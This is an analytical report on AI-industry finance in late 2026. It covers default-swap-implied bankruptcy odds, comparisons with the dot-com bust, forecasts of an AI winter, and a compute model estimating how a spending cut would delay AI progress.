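A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower failing to repay. In mid-October, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt for five years cost $11.30 a year. Suppose that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption. The price then implies

yearly rate of default = 0.113 / 0.6 ≈ 0.188

chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−0.188 × 5) ≈ 61%.

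Protos gives nearly the same figure. That figure is probably too high as a forecast, because sellers of the insurance charge for taking the risk as well as for the expected loss. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave CoreWeave a 28% chance of bankruptcy by 2029, while the insurance price implies about 43% over three years.

The cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave reached records on 25 November, though a record cost can still be low. Insuring Nvidia's debt cost 1.39% a year on 6 November, after rising 76% in a month, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* (2026). By the same formula, this implies an 11% chance of default within five years, compared with 22% for Oracle, whose debt cost 2.98% a year to insure.

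Some buyers of this insurance are also not especially worried that the company will fail. A bank that has lent heavily to Oracle may insure part of the loan to reduce its exposure, and heavy borrowing leads more lenders to do this. So the records are good evidence that lenders had more AI debt than they wanted, but weak evidence that Alphabet or Nvidia was in danger.

It is hard to tell who would bear the losses. According to The Standard (2026), the European Central Bank warned that AI debt is opaque, partly because the companies own shares in one another and have promised to buy from one another.

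### Comparing 2026 with 2000

Around 23 November, in a column that Mint (2026) republished, James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal looked at seven technology companies that were listed in both booms. He compared how far each company's shares had fallen from their high to the end of 2000 with how far they had fallen from their 2026 high by the time he wrote.

| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
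|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |
| Average (calculated) | 52% | 51% |

The averages are almost identical in large part because of which companies were chosen. All seven survived the dot-com bust, so the first column leaves out WorldCom, PSINet and others whose shareholders lost everything. Six of them mainly sell chips or other hardware, and makers of these were among the worst-hit companies in 2026. The Nasdaq as a whole had lost about half its value by the end of 2000, while in November 2026 even the Nasdaq-100 was only briefly 20% below its record.

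Some of the 2026 falls also followed very fast rises. Micron's shares almost quadrupled in three months and then fell by more than half, so they were still worth nearly twice as much as before the rise. The percentage falls therefore overstate the losses of anyone who bought before the last few months. Many technology shares had also soared before March 2000, so the fast rises don't make the two booms different in kind.

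The periods also differ, since the first column covers up to nine months from the Nasdaq's peak in March 2000, while the chip index's fall is measured over five months from its peak in June 2026. Mackintosh also wrote near the low point. If his figure for Nvidia runs to Friday 20 November, the shares were only about 32% below their high by the following Monday, when Huang returned.

On the other hand, 2000 was only the start of the dot-com bust. Cisco's shares had halved by the end of that year, halved again in the next three months and eventually fell almost 90%. A similar first fall doesn't mean AI shares will go on to fall as far, but the start of such a bust would look much like this.

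Mackintosh considers the absence of a recession so far a big difference from the dot-com crash. The recession of 2001 hurt companies that had nothing to do with the internet and contributed to a second wave of selling. In November 2026 American employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, after adding 144,000 in October. Unemployment fell to 4%, partly because people left the workforce. One weak month isn't a recession, but the earlier recession didn't start until March 2001, a year after the Nasdaq's peak, so it was too early in December 2026 to say that the economy had escaped one.

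Mackintosh concludes that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers had burst, and that nobody could yet know whether a larger one was deflating. The data support the claim that a mini-bubble burst better than they support a direct comparison with 2000. He also describes how the fall could spread, with companies whose shares have dropped cutting their spending, their suppliers and lenders losing money, and demand falling further.

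### Earnings, spending plans and the definition of a winter

The companies' business results had not fallen with their shares. In late November the server maker Dell raised its annual revenue and profit forecasts for the third time that year, but its shares fell. They had still more than doubled over the year. Shares in its rival HPE fell 16.3% after HPE raised its revenue forecast, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

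Nvidia's revenue had roughly doubled in the year to July, and the company reported its next quarter's results on 17 November. But by 3 December its advisers had not finished the formal report it had to file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC was reportedly looking into possible accounting issues (Deutscher 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*). Nvidia's latest results are therefore less certain than usual.

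Strong sales at suppliers are also limited evidence about the future, because they reflect decisions customers made earlier. Lucent's sales peaked shortly before its customers stopped buying. Dell's forecast is somewhat better evidence, since it covers orders Dell still has to deliver.

Borrowing also continued. According to UA.News, Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond issues between 29 October and early November, which raised $67 billion. Bank of America expected AI-related borrowing to rise 31% to $685 billion in 2027 and then fall 23% in 2028. The analyst Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology shares, now expected capex growth to peak in 2027 instead of a year or two later, but still thought spending would easily exceed $1 trillion that year.

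By early December, AI share prices had fallen sharply and CoreWeave's borrowing costs had risen far above those of most companies, but there had been no AI winter. For hyperscalers' annual capex to halve from its 2026 level of $777 billion, it would have to fall below $390 billion, less than they spent in 2025, and forecasters still expected it to rise. Bank of America expected borrowing to fall by 23% in 2028. Even if total AI investment fell by the same percentage, that would be less than half the fall the definition requires.

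The neoclouds are too small to cause a winter by themselves. CoreWeave planned to spend $35 billion to $39 billion in 2026, about 5% of the hyperscalers' total. The neoclouds' troubles would matter more if lenders started to treat Oracle or OpenAI's other suppliers the same way.

A winter could still have begun without being visible yet. Companies commit to data centres years ahead, so annual spending can keep rising for some time after they stop approving new ones. Cancelled orders and delayed projects would show the change sooner.

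### What caused the fall

Investors and analysts proposed at least five causes. Each would leave different evidence behind.

| Proposed cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Financing | Companies with signed customers cancel projects because they can't borrow |
| Politics | Building moves abroad, and existing computing capacity becomes more expensive |
| Interest rates | AI shares fall when government bond yields rise, and other indebted companies fall with them |
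| Nvidia's troubles | Nvidia falls while its rivals gain, and the market recovers once the investigations end |
| Doubts about returns | Computing capacity becomes cheaper, and customers cancel orders even where money and permits are available |

Interest rates are the weakest explanation for the timing of the fall. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.28% on the day of the Nasdaq's record, and traders already largely expected a rate rise in December, according to Khaleej Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq hit record highs as Treasury yields stall, oil slips* (2026). The yield fell to 4.84% on 5 November and to about 5% on 4 December. If rates were the main cause, AI shares should have risen on those days, as homebuilders' shares did on 4 December. Higher rates probably still worsened the fall, because they had made borrowing harder for the neoclouds since late summer.

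Nvidia's troubles clearly moved the market, since Huang's return lifted it so much in a day. But many AI shares reached new lows two days later. AMD fell further than Nvidia on 5 November, although it should have gained from its rival's difficulties. The selling had also started before the first reports about Huang appeared on 29 October.

Politics explains the fall on 5 November much better. Shares in companies that supply data centres with power equipment fell along with those of chip makers, and UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Politics can't explain why CoreWeave's bonds had collapsed three weeks earlier, though some investors may have anticipated the result.

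Financing and doubts about returns are the hardest to separate, because lenders charge more when they doubt that a project will earn enough to repay them. CoreWeave's loan helps to distinguish them, because the company could borrow cheaply against Meta's contract but only at a very high cost on its own credit. Money for AI was therefore available in general, and lenders seem to have doubted particular borrowers and their customers, especially those that depended on OpenAI.

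The market's reaction on 4 December suggests the same thing. Investors learned about OpenAI's revenue and Nvidia's late filing within hours of each other, so nobody can divide the American losses neatly between the two. But in Tokyo, before Wall Street opened, shares in OpenAI's backer SoftBank went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7%. Anthropic's shares rose, though they should have fallen if investors had concluded that AI in general wouldn't be profitable. The rise suggests that some investors thought OpenAI was losing business to a competitor.

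The price of existing computing capacity is probably the best way to tell whether politics or weak demand caused the fall in AI shares, because limits on building would raise that price and a lack of customers would lower it. The recent rise in prices for older Nvidia chips fits a shortage much better than a glut, but prices could drop quickly if OpenAI had to cut back.

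## How likely a winter is, and what it would do to AI progress

In March 2023 Grunewald gave a 5% chance that annual global AI investment would fall by at least half by 2030. Two commenters on his article put it above 30%. The forecast still has four years to run, but we can already check many of his reasons, as well as William Eden's reasons for expecting a winter.

### Eden's and Grunewald's reasons in late 2026

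Eden argued that AI was too unreliable, wouldn't get much better and wouldn't pay. He was most clearly wrong about improvement. He expected the world's computing power to grow at most another 100-fold, which he thought was too little for AI that could transform the economy. The industry probably hasn't reached that ceiling. Hyperscalers' capex grew about fivefold from 2023 to 2026, and Grunewald assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, so their yearly purchases of computing power may have grown about 14-fold. AI still improved enormously, with the 50% time horizon rising roughly 600-fold, from four minutes for GPT-4 to about a working week for GPT-6 Astra.

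Progress has also roughly matched what optimists expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey of people, most of whom expected human-level AI by 2040. Their median forecasts of 2025 results on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

Eden was closer to right about reliability. The Princeton researchers found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, and few AI systems act alone in high-stakes work. But he was wrong to conclude that AI would therefore earn little, as the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic shows.

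Grunewald was too optimistic about profits. He thought ChatGPT and similar products would be profitable within one or two years, if they weren't already. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit three years later, and OpenAI still loses money.

One of Grunewald's main reasons for doubting a winter also no longer holds. He believed investors were betting on ordinary products that would save labour, because anyone who expected human-level AI soon would be investing far more than a few hundred million dollars at a time. Investors now put in tens of billions at a time and need much larger returns. Grunewald thought a winter would most likely come because AI stopped becoming more useful, for example if larger models stopped improving or developers ran out of good data. In 2026 the models kept improving, but the first signs of strain came from debt.

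### What forecasters expect

Most questions on forecasting sites are about events that resemble an AI winter but don't meet its definition. In June 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 20% chance of an "AI bubble burst" that year, according to CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026). In April, Manifold users gave a 39% chance on *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*. That question can resolve as "yes" without any fall in spending. It requires that three major news outlets describe a burst AI bubble or a crash, and that either AI venture funding falls or three leading companies' shares fall by at least 30% for three months.

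FutureSearch gave a 13% chance of a pullback in AI capital spending. It found that companies were generally moving data centres elsewhere when they met local opposition. Despite headlines about cancelled projects, forecasts of what North American hyperscalers would build for themselves had changed by only about 1%.

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a public bet between two people, with revenue at three prominent AI companies as the test. One criterion was that Nvidia's data-centre revenue would fall below $8.5 billion in some quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt, who bet on a crash, gave himself about a one-in-four chance of winning, while his opponent put it at about 4%. Fortune reported that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so it would have had to fall by about 90% to meet this criterion. Remmelt's main forecast is a crash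 by 2029, because he thinks AI companies are spending too much on data centres for products that are becoming interchangeable.

| Forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald, March 2023 | Annual AI investment falls by at least half by 2030 | 5% |
| Two commenters on his article, March 2023 | A fall of that kind | More than 30% |
| Polymarket traders, June 2026 | An AI bubble bursts in 2026 | 20% |
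| Manifold users, April 2026 | News outlets report a burst AI bubble, after a lasting fall in shares or funding, before 2028 | 39% |
| FutureSearch | AI companies cut back their capex plans | 13% |
| The two bettors | Revenue at leading AI companies collapses by the end of 2026 | About 25% and 4% |

Other forecasters still expect strong growth. In October 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that yearly investment in AI companies would rise from $634 billion in 2025 to $1.94 trillion in 2032, according to a summary beside the question *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in AI* (will_aldred and elifland, 2023). That is about 17% growth a year, but investment could still halve and recover in between. In June 2026, Metaculus users gave a 70% chance that the two largest AI developers would have a combined revenue run rate above $1 trillion in 2030. Revenue on that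 scale would make a winter much less likely. But that forecast came from only nine people, and OpenAI's revenue stalled a few months later.

A market that is probably in a bubble may not crash soon. *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026) reports on a study that used language models to analyse nearly 796,000 articles published in The Economist over 170 years. The researchers estimated a probability of up to 97% that the American stock market was in a bubble at the end of September 2026, higher than at the dot-com peak. But they found that the press exaggerates the danger. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major market collapse within six months, but such collapses happened only about 5.7% of the time.

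Past falls in investment suggest roughly how far AI spending could fall. Grunewald lists drops of 49% in corporate AI investment (2014 to 2015), 48% in private investment in cryptocurrency companies (2018 to 2019), and 24% in solar energy investment (2011 to 2013). Telecoms investment fell by about half after 2000. So falls of nearly half are common once a boom ends, although Grunewald chose his examples because investment had fallen.

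If there is a 40% chance that AI investment falls substantially by 2030, and a one in three chance that such a fall reaches 50% and lasts, the chance of a winter is about 13%. If those chances are 60% and one in two, it is 30%. These inputs are guesses, but it is hard to find plausible ones that give a result as low as 5%, because much of the spending now depends on debt and on two developers that have promised to spend more than they earn.

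If hyperscaler capex reaches $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then halves, it will still be $550 billion, about a third more than in 2025.

### When shares fall but spending doesn't

Share prices can halve much more easily than investment can, so Todd treats the two separately. In May 2024 he calculated from option prices that Nvidia's shares had about a 15% chance of falling by more than half within a year. Grunewald estimated only a 5% chance that investment would halve over nearly eight years.

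AI share prices can fall sharply without a similar fall in spending. Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022, the last big fall before the boom, but hyperscalers' capex fell only 3% in 2023 and then rose 56% in 2024. AI shares also fell sharply in autumn 2026, while analysts still expected spending to rise.

A fall in share prices can still reduce spending at companies that need outside money. OpenAI then has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and lenders charge Oracle and CoreWeave more. The hyperscalers have been better protected because their profits covered most of their spending, but that protection is weakening. The research company Capital Economics expects their combined free cash flow (the cash left after capex) to turn negative in 2027, according to Realtid's *AI-bubblan kan spricka* (2026). It also expects the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to fall 21% that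 year.

Losses could also reach investors who own few technology shares. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) reports that technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data-centre spending into separate companies funded by Wall Street firms. Transformer thought a crash was highly likely, although it didn't consider AI itself a bubble. It predicted share prices well, but hyperscalers' capex still rose by about 87% in 2026.

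### Computing capacity after spending halves

Halving capex doesn't halve computing capacity, because companies still add to the chips and data centres they already own.

Suppose, for illustration, that the industry owns $1,500 billion of computing equipment and buildings, and that 20% of it wears out or becomes uneconomic each year. That is a loss of $300 billion. After a year of spending $800 billion, the stock would be

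1,500 − 300 + 800 = $2,000 billion, or 33% more.

With spending cut to $400 billion, it would be

1,500 − 300 + 400 = $1,600 billion, or about 7% more.

The stock would shrink only if companies spent less than $300 billion a year, a cut of more than 62%. If spending stayed at $400 billion, the stock would keep growing, but more slowly each year. It would reach $1,680 billion after two years and $1,744 billion after three. It would never pass $2,000 billion, because at that level the whole $400 billion would be needed to replace old equipment.

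Falling chip prices partly offset the cut. If a dollar buys 40% more computing than it did when companies built the existing stock, which is close to the rate Grunewald used, $400 billion adds as much capacity as $560 billion did then. Capacity then grows by 17% in the first year, compared with 55% without the cut.

The computing used for research could still shrink while total capacity grows. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent almost three times as much on computing for research, training and internal use as on serving customers. A developer that runs short of money can cut research without immediately losing revenue. But developers that still had money could rent chips cheaply in a glut.

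### From research computing to time horizons

The model by Whitfill and colleagues connects these growth rates to AI progress. It has two equations. In the first, an AI system's time horizon depends on the computing used to train it and on how well its algorithms use that computing:

time horizon = F(A × C).

C is training compute, and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the compute. F stands for whatever relationship connects C and A to the time horizon.

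The other equation describes how algorithms improve. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β.

E is the compute used for experiments. The number λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For algorithms to keep improving at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A, so

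growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of E.

Now let s be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Then

growth rate of time horizon = s × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A).

Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model is possible only if s is constant. If developers also divide their research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E grow at the same rate. The result is

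growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together, these values give about 0.89, so time horizons grow slightly more slowly than research compute. This roughly matches OpenAI's record, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

Their test on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families supports a constant s, except that the larger models did a little worse than it predicts. This may be because Llama's developers trained every size on the same text, which left the largest models with too little data for their size. After correcting for this, a single value of s explained about 95% of the remaining variation, up from 91%.

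In OpenAI's spending projections, reported in September 2025, compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, that slowdown delays AI's ability to do month-long tasks by four years at a 50% success rate (from 2029 to 2033) and by seven years at 80%.

In this model, halving the growth rate of compute lengthens the time horizon's doubling time from four months to eight, so the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold a year instead of eightfold. But halving spending can slow the growth of compute by much more than half, as the stock example shows. The table starts from a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, about that of GPT-6 Astra, and gives the time until AI can do tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours). It assumes that the doubling time is four months before any cut and that the first-year growth rates continue throughout.

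| Case | Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | Unchanged | 4 months | About 2 years |
| Growth of compute halves | Half as fast | 8 months | Almost 4 years |
| Spending halves, chips get cheaper | 17% instead of 55% | 11 months | About 5 years |
| Spending halves, chips don't get cheaper | 7% instead of 33% | 18 months | More than 8 years |

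An AI winter could therefore delay progress by years even if the industry's computing capacity never shrank. The delay would be longer if low spending made capacity grow more slowly each year, and shorter if spending soon recovered.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The most important assumption in Whitfill and colleagues' model is that compute limits research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their model would stop working if one began.

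They also tried a version of the model in which algorithmic progress depends on human researchers as well as experiments. In that version, if the number of researchers kept growing while the growth of compute halved, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. This small difference could widen if AI systems did research, because their numbers could grow much faster than human staff. But they also run on chips, so a lack of compute would limit them too.

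Recent progress suggests the model overstates the role of compute. The time horizon's doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. If compute explained this, developers' research compute would have had to grow roughly eight- to tenfold a year. OpenAI's total spending on compute grew only about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI, which would mean about threefold growth in compute after accounting for cheaper chips. New training methods and AI's help with research may account for much of the rest. The comparison covers only one company and stops in mid-2025, and compute growth may have accelerated since.

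The forecast dates have also been too late so far. On the old trend, AI would reach month-long tasks in 2029, which implies week-long tasks in late 2027 or 2028. By METR's figures, GPT-6 Astra reached week-long tasks in November 2026, though METR has changed its tasks since the forecast.

OpenAI's spending projection is a weak basis for forecasting the industry. OpenAI has since signed larger contracts and then missed its revenue target, so its compute could grow faster or slower than it expected in 2025. Other developers could also overtake it. But a slowdown around 2028 still looks plausible, because analysts expect hyperscaler capex to stay roughly level from 2028 to 2030. A commenter on Grunewald's article called a similar outcome an "AI autumn", in which investment stays steady but progress slows.

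However, there are some signs that larger models gain less from extra compute. If so, slower spending would delay harder tasks by more than Whitfill and colleagues' main forecast implies. When they let s fall as compute grew, their model fitted the data slightly better, and the forecast delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. AI has already reached that milestone, so the seven-year figure is useful mainly for showing how sensitive the forecast is to this assumption.

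How much progress comes from algorithms is also very uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

### Longer lead times without a crash

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of compute would slow even without a crash, because larger projects take longer to build. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they are likely to pay for a smaller increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding whether to continue. That wait includes the lead time between planning a project and releasing its model.

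| An AI developer's investment in computing | Main cause of delay | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
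| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this until about 2035. Developers could keep increasing training compute for another year or two by taking compute from other uses, but that would leave less for experiments.

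The estimate is uncertain because companies can sometimes build much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have raised the money, and a government could speed up construction if it made AI a national priority.

Investors have also waited less than Epoch AI expected. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to spend about $1.65 trillion on computing without first seeing what each generation of models earns. Not waiting removes some of the delay and makes a mistake more expensive. But local opposition to data centres could make lead times longer than Epoch AI assumed.

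Lead times would also delay the effects of a crash. Projects already under construction would keep adding capacity for a year or more after companies stopped approving new ones. Once spending recovered, companies would again have to wait years for new data centres and power plants. A two-year fall in spending from 2027 could therefore slow AI progress most around 2029 or 2030, when investors might already be optimistic again.

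### How long a crash would delay AI

Some people who worry about dangerous AI think a crash would barely delay it. Developers would keep their trained models and most of their chips, and governments might replace some of the private money if they considered AI a matter of national security.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, gives numbers that support this view. It cites an optimistic projection that models released by 2031 will have 200 to 400 times as much compute as those in use when it was written. A burst bubble might cut this by a factor of three at most, leaving about 70 to 130 times as much. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, cutting compute to a third makes the time horizon about 2.6 times shorter. AI would make that up in six months if the horizon doubled every four months, or in a year if it doubled every eight.

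The much longer delays in their own forecast come from assuming that compute growth slows permanently. With a permanent slowdown, the delay is longer the harder the task, whereas the delay from a temporary crash stops growing once investment returns to its old growth rate. The investor Ruchir Sharma expects something closer to a temporary crash, with damage that would be "severe but not permanent", as quoted in The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026).

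A participant in *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* was less sure that the money would return. If the bubble burst completely, developers might be unable to pay to train new models, even if human-level AI seemed close. Governments could step in, but it is uncertain whether they would or how much they would spend.

Todd's estimate lies between these views. He thought a 50% fall in AI shares might push back his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years. Part of that change would be because developers had less money, and the rest because the fall could be a sign that AI was spreading more slowly than investors had hoped.

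A crash would probably delay trusted uses of AI more than dangerous ones. An attacker can try a cyberattack many times and needs only one success, so a system that works half the time may be good enough. A hospital needs a system that almost never fails, and slower growth in compute delays high success rates the most. Medical AI would also need trials, which companies might struggle to fund after a crash.
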